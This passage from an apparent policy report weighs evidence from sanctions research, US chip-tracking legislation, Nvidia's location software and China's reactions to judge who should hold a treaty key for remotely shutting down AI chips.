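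Of the 576 successes on the wider definition, 262 came before anyone imposed a sanction. These cases are the closest to what a chip treaty is meant to achieve. A dataset of imposed sanctions leaves them out, so it can mislead readers about how credible threats are. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) explains that if targets take threats from international institutions seriously, most will give in early, and the institutions will impose sanctions only on the stubborn ones. Those sanctions will often fail, so the institutions will look weak in the data even though most of their threats worked.

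### Why coalitions first looked weaker

Early studies found that sanctions by one state worked at least as well as joint ones. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, observed that joint sanctions can do more economic damage yet often achieve less politically. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, examined 110 of the Hufbauer team's cases to find out why. One state acted alone in 61 of them, and only ten involved significant cooperation.

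Drezner's statistical model estimates how large a concession the target made, after allowing for the economic damage and several other factors. The table uses his published coefficients to compare sanctions backed by significant cooperation with sanctions imposed by one state alone. Each unit in the table is one standard deviation of the variation his model leaves unexplained.

| Who imposes the sanctions | Difference if economic damage is equal | Difference with the average damage each caused |
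|---|---|---|
| Broad coalition without an institution | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Broad coalition backed by an institution | +0.5 | +1.0 |

*Calculated from Drezner's coefficients and his average damage figures. Positive numbers mean larger concessions than one state obtained alone.*

Sanctions by a coalition without an institution are much less effective, and this effect is statistically significant. The advantage of institutional backing over acting alone is much less certain, because it rests on so few broad coalitions. When cooperation is minor, the same coefficients imply that institutionally backed sanctions are slightly less effective than those of one state acting alone. Drezner's claim that institutional sanctions are significantly more effective than unilateral ones therefore overstates what his numbers show for small groups.

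Smuggling does not seem to explain the penalty, because even without an institution, average damage to the target rose from about 1 per cent of national income when one state acted alone to 3.3 per cent with significant cooperation. Drezner blames the penalty on governments that changed their minds. In January 1980 the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan, and the other main exporters promised not to take advantage. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina dropped out within days, Australia and Canada later increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

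Drezner thinks institutions prevent this by reassuring members that the others will maintain sanctions, by giving governments an excuse to resist business lobbies, and by compensating the members that lose most. Jordan and Turkey received such payments for keeping up sanctions on Iraq. A chip treaty could likewise set aside money for members whose firms would lose business in a shutdown.

### Newer data favour institutions more than numbers

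Bapat and Morgan's *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009) retested the question on the 888 cases in the first version of TIES and found that joint sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. In the 2014 update, the target gave in at least partly in 170 of 335 joint cases (51 per cent) and 214 of 689 unilateral cases (31 per cent).

The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the cases. TIES also covers different kinds of cases from the Hufbauer team's older data. Nearly half of the TIES cases are pure trade disputes, and the average case lasts 2.4 years, compared with 6.4 in the older data. Tariff disputes are a poor guide to how a state would behave if it thought its security depended on AI.

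The number of demands may matter more than the number of states making them. *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan, 2002) uses a spatial model that treats each demand as a dimension and each state's preferred outcome as a point. With one demand, coalition members differ only in how far they want the target to move. With several, the target can satisfy the members that care most about one issue and isolate the rest. If key holders demanded both inspections and compensation for lost trade, for example, the target could pay the compensation and win back the signatures of holders who mainly wanted money. Bapat and Morgan also found that the effect of joint action depended on the number of issues and on institutional involvement. A shutdown clause would therefore be easier to sustain if it set a single condition for restoring licences.

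To find out which results survive a change of method, Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors that earlier researchers had linked to success and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. Across 842 cases of threats and sanctions, only the involvement of an international institution and a severe cost to the target predicted success whatever else the model included. Both results also held for threats and for imposed sanctions separately. Having more than one sanctioning state had no consistent effect, so the raw advantage of joint sanctions in TIES may come largely from institutions and heavier costs.

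Their results for threats have some bearing on a supplier state. Threats succeeded somewhat more often when the United States led, but somewhat less often when they involved restricting exports, the measure most like refusing to license chips. Both findings depended on which other variables the model included. The sanctioning state's power relative to the target made no consistent difference.

These findings do not directly rank the possible key holders. An international agency, a consortium with a treaty council and a group sharing a key under treaty rules would probably all count as institutional. A supplier state that withheld licences on a treaty body's instructions might also count. The data do count against a supplier state that recruits allies case by case, without a standing body to keep them together.

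Research since 2020 has shown more about how sanctions coalitions form than about whether they succeed. In the TIES cases, a leading state that had kept to its past sanctions was more likely to act jointly. Long membership of institutions that coordinate sanctions made joint action more likely for states with a poor record. A new coalition led by a supplier with a history of abandoning agreements might therefore be harder to form. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* now covers 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022 and separates joint sanctions from unilateral ones, which will allow researchers to check the older findings on cases that include the recent sanctions on Russia.

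### Which disputes reach the data

States choose when to act together, and this choice could produce either of the conflicting results. Suppose there are 100 easy disputes and 100 hard ones. A state acting alone succeeds in 60 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, and joint action adds ten percentage points to each rate. If states act jointly in 80 of the hard disputes and 20 of the easy ones, and alone in the rest, joint action will look worse, succeeding 38 per cent of the time against 52 per cent for unilateral action, even though it raises the success rate in both kinds of dispute.

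The opposite pattern can arise just as easily. Suppose joint action makes no difference, but states prefer to join when they expect to win, and so act together in 80 of the easy disputes and 20 of the hard ones. Joint action then succeeds 52 per cent of the time and unilateral action 28 per cent, close to the gap in TIES.

Drezner checked whether coalitions form in harder disputes. He found no significant link between cooperation and either territorial quarrels or hostile relations between the two sides. But cooperation was more common when another government was helping the target, which suggests that joint cases differed from the others in at least one important way. His model controls for that help, though it cannot control for unmeasured factors such as how determined each side was.

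TIES reduces the selection problem by including threats, but only those made in public. It has no record of a state that never breaks a treaty because it expects a shutdown, or of a threat so weak that nobody bothers to make it. The success rate of recorded threats therefore doesn't estimate *s*, the probability of shutdown in the earlier model, and it could be well above or below the rate at which a standing treaty deters violations.

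### Sanctions and armed conflict

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, found that military force became more likely between two states after one had sanctioned the other. Democracies that imposed sanctions were especially likely to enter a military dispute. They attribute this to leaders having committed themselves in public, which made it hard to back down. But serious disputes tend to lead to both sanctions and force, so the sanctions may not have caused the fighting.

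There is less evidence on whether joint sanctions are safer. In Drezner's data, neither cooperation nor institutional backing was significantly associated with whether the leading state threatened or used force. This finding is little help in judging whether the target would retaliate, and TIES has no variable for retaliation. Researchers would need to collect new data to learn whether targets respond to joint sanctions with fewer cyberattacks or seizures.

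In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the threat of international blockade between the world wars, meant to keep the peace, encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to make themselves self-sufficient, partly by conquest. The League of Nations backed that threat, so having an institution behind sanctions does not remove a target's reason to act before they are imposed.

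The 1941 oil embargo on Japan is the case most like a chip allowance running down. That summer the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off Japan's oil, about four-fifths of which had come from the United States. Japan had stocks for two years at most, and in December it attacked all three. The embargo was not the only cause, since Japan was already at war in China and had other reasons to expand. Japan could replace the oil by seizing fields in the Dutch East Indies, whereas one seized share of a chip key would be useless on its own. But a state whose chip allowance was running down would have the same reason to act before it ran out.

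### Where a chip lock differs from a trade sanction

Trade sanctions usually do more economic damage when more states join them. Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2015) estimate that UN sanctions reduce a target's growth by more than two percentage points a year, while sanctions by the United States alone reduce it by one point or less. With a chip lock, however, whoever holds the key can stop every chip that depends on it without allies. The supplier state would need other countries' help mainly to keep the target from buying replacements. The case for joint control therefore rests more on whether the shutdown would last and on what other governments would infer from it, as in Thompson's signalling argument.

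A chip lock also works much faster than sanctions, which leak and may take years to hurt. Chips with a six-day licence stop within a week if the target runs them continuously. A coalition that collapsed after three months would have failed at a grain embargo but might still have disrupted an important training run. The severity of the loss should also help, since heavy costs consistently predict success. But even the broadest coalitions in Drezner's data cost their targets less than 4 per cent of national income on average. Nobody can safely extrapolate from that to a state that loses most of its computing power at once.

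Argentina could abandon the embargo on its own because it had grain to sell, but a key holder in a threshold scheme could not abandon a shutdown alone because it needs others to sign with it. This protection is weaker when fewer holders are refusing to sign. Suppose there are five holders and a licence needs three signatures. If all five refuse, the target must win over three of them. If only three refuse, the other two are already willing to sign, and the target needs just one more.

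Suppose, as an invented example, that each refusing holder has a 5 per cent chance every month of giving in for good. A single holder would have a 0.74 probability of sustaining the shutdown for six months. With five holders, the probability would be 0.40 if three refused and 0.88 if all five did. The smallest group able to block licences could therefore start a shutdown that it could not sustain. Without a public record of every licence, the holders still refusing might not notice that another had given in.

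## How governments and firms have reacted to chip controls since 2025

No government has publicly claimed to hold a key that can stop AI chips in another country. But since 2025 the United States, today's main supplier state, has tried to extend its control over chips after delivery. Reactions to these efforts are the closest evidence of how buyers would respond to a key held by a supplier. A licence lock would let the key holder prevent a chip from starting and stop one that is already running. The American measures in force or before Congress in early December 2026 would only locate chips or restrict their use by law.

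### The start-up lock that Congress left out

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed computer chips, proposed a plan in May 2025 covering two of the three powers. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he wanted the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking exported AI chips and for preventing them from booting without a proper export licence. Preventing them from booting would have been harder to build than tracking. Foster wanted to stop smuggling into China rather than support a treaty.

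A lock that worked only at start-up would still give its holder some power over chips in use, because data-centre chips restart after repairs, updates and power faults. If one chip in 50 had to restart on an average day (an invented figure), refusing to unlock chips would stop about 45 per cent of the target's chips within a month. A target that expected the refusal would avoid restarts, which would slow the effect. Petrie's licence lock would work much faster.

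The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced that month, kept only the location half. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is dated 8 May. The bill's closest provision to shutdown was an order to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function.

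Later drafts of the Chip Security Act required less of the chip itself. A July 2025 text in the U.S. House accepted on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to location signals, and an August text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the deadline to a year. The House committee's version of March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), keeps the one-year deadline. It calls for reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and periodic audits would count. The Commerce Department could therefore apply the Act without any change to the hardware. Rehman objects that audits on a known schedule give smugglers time to hide the evidence, and notes that nuclear inspectors use short notice for this reason.

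The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*), but it had not become law by early December. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)), although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). An advocate of AI controls put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

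Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that if the bill passes, the government could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but still could not disable it. Foster wants to go further with a bill he plans for 2027, which would require licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Published descriptions of the plan don't specify who would sign the licences or whether they would expire. Without an expiry date, a chip that had already started could presumably keep running.

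### What Nvidia refused and what it built

Nvidia rejected remote shutdown of its chips in an August 2025 statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and cited the failure of the Clipper chip. The company accepted optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

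The argument about hackers applies better to an off command, which an intruder could send to every chip at once, than to a licence lock. Nvidia's complaint about a control beyond the user's reach applies to any lock that could enforce a treaty, since a state leaving the treaty would turn off a lock it controlled. But the statement is mainly about secret or imposed controls and doesn't consider a lock that the buyer's government has openly accepted in a treaty. Nvidia also had sales to protect, in China and elsewhere.

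Nvidia's own location software followed within months. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) described an optional update that relied on security functions already in Nvidia's newest chips. The software works partly by timing messages between the chip and a server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The chip also has to prove its identity, because otherwise its owner could have another computer in Singapore respond in its place.

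Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends the data to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It can check cryptographically that chips from the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, are genuine, but it cannot do this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

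Nvidia later made the software a requirement for some customers. Early in November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. They must use the tool to show American auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not announced any penalty for firms that refuse (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

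Political pressure explains much of this change. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected smuggling to China. Press reports about a former Megaspeed executive's ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also caused a scandal in Washington. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Huang told senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, but that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted any (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

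Firms' public claims about what is possible may also be unreliable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him privately that of course the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Treaty negotiators would need independent engineers to judge similar claims about locks.

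Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence cannot shut down chips, but it gives the company part of the register of who owns which chips that a selective shutdown would require. That part covers more than 100,000 chips. If an agency or group of states held the key but relied on this register, it would depend on an American company to identify whose chips it was shutting down.

### Control by legal order

The Commerce Department has also begun to regulate how foreign data centres use chips they already have. On 15 November 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on renting computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The rule took effect four days later. A data centre needs an American licence to give such a company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide.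 The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Locates chips | Refuses to let them start | Stops them while they run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster's plan of May 2025 | Not adopted; he plans a new licensing bill for 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
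| Chip Security Act | In the Senate's defence bill, not law | Yes, by signals, audits or other means | No | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use, and compulsory for some foreign cloud firms | Yes | No | No |
| Remote-access rule | In force | No | No, but restricts some uses by law | No, but restricts some uses by law |

The BIS rule on remote access to American AI chips relies on penalties rather than cryptography. Firms that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face limits on future chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That threat works on a company that wants more American chips, but a state that had left a treaty and expected no more of them could ignore it.

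The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a new law to give it that authority. The bureau's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. Treating a supplier state as a single key holder therefore overlooks some of the internal politics that would decide whether it used the key.

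Recent sales policy also gives reason to doubt that a supplier state would act consistently. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By November, lawmakers were circulating a bill to ban sales of the most advanced chips to China permanently. A target might doubt that a government which earned money from the chips would turn them off, and a compliant buyer might not trust today's terms to last. Both doubts weaken the case for giving a supplier state the key, although a treaty would bind it more tightly than export policy does.

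### Beijing's suspicion of the H20

China objected before any of these tracking measures took effect. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. The regulator told the company to explain the risk of back doors in the chip and to submit supporting documents. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

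The bill then before Congress would not have required any means of disabling chips. But Foster had publicly proposed a start-up lock less than three months earlier, so Beijing had some reason to suspect that tracking would lead to further controls. Nvidia issued its statement against kill switches within a week. The regulator appears never to have published evidence that the H20 contains a remote shut-off.

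China's guidance to chip buyers became public mainly through press reports based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20, especially for government or national security work. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The newspaper also reported that regulators had concluded that Chinese chips now matched the Nvidia products that US rules allowed into China. It said officials were offended when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

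Fear of a remote shutdown could explain a warning about government use better than a ban on commercial orders. Suppose a company values an Nvidia cluster at 100 and a Chinese one at 80, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Washington would disable the Nvidia cluster. If it would then lose the full 100, the risk lowers the cluster's value to 95, and the company should still buy it. A defence ministry with the same valuations that would lose 1,000 in a crisis would subtract 50, leaving 50, and choose the Chinese cluster. A ban on commercial orders therefore suggests either that officials thought a shutdown was much more likely or that they wanted to build up China's own chip industry. The report about matching Chinese chips supports the second explanation.

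The question was still unsettled in late 2026. The United States had allowed H200 sales case by case since January, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. None of the chips approved for China had shipped by May, and Nvidia said in November that it had since halted H200 shipments there. Press reports in January first said that Chinese customs had told import agents the H200 was not permitted, then that Beijing had approved some purchases. In November, China's Foreign Ministry rejected the spying claims in the Nvidia affair as a smear but did not address locks.

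Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025. By August 2026, its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard. Nobody can say how much of that loss came from suspicion of a shutdown key, because American limits and Chinese industrial policy were also reducing sales. However, China's regulator challenged a chip over a capability it had not been shown to have. Suspicion of a supplier's key can therefore lead to official inquiries and lost trust before any key exists.

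Early talk of remote disabling could also weaken a future treaty by helping to create a stock of chips without locks years before negotiations begin. Chips that China makes for itself would have a lock only if China agreed to add one. In the earlier model, a shutdown no longer deterred a country from leaving the treaty once about a quarter of its useful computing power had no lock.

China has also shown that it can retaliate against export controls. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics factories depend on, with special scrutiny of exports for advanced chips. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, and after he met President Xi at the end of October both governments suspended their measures for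 a year. The two governments were also disputing tariffs and port fees, so chip controls were only one cause of China's response. Still, a supplier state that considered shutting down China's chips would have to expect similar retaliation, which makes a shutdown threat less credible.

### Buyers without chips of their own

Countries that cannot replace American chips have mostly accepted more supervision. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies welcomed the decision. They accepted oversight in return for new chips, but they might not accept a lock that could turn those chips off.

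Malaysia does some of the oversight itself. In July 2025, under American pressure over smuggling, it began to require permits for exporting or reshipping American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Shortly afterwards, the new American rule added Malaysia and four other countries to those that need licences for advanced chips. A government that compiles its own register can check a supplier's claims about chips on its territory, which it could not do if Fleet Intelligence were the only record.

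American allies have objected to unequal treatment and to dependence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to many members of the European Union while exempting others. The European Commission expressed concern the same day and argued that EU members were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Allies that object to limits on buying chips would probably also object if a supplier state could shut down some treaty members' chips more easily than others'.

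In April 2025, Microsoft responded to European concern by promising to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A supplier of chips that can be shut down remotely could make the same promise, but it would still have to obey the order if it lost in an American court. European buyers would be better protected if the supplier could not shut down the chips on its own.

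Nobody has offered buyers that protection for AI chips. Since 2025, governments and firms have reacted only to control by one supplier state or one of its companies, so their reactions don't show how China, the Gulf states or Europe would respond to an agency or to a key they shared. A shared key might reassure a government that feared an American decision to stop its chips, but it would not resolve the Chinese regulator's 2025 question about whether the H20 contained a hidden control. For that, buyers would need to inspect the chip's design and firmware, or build part of the lock themselves, as in Aarne and Petrie's device with two security processors from rival blocs.
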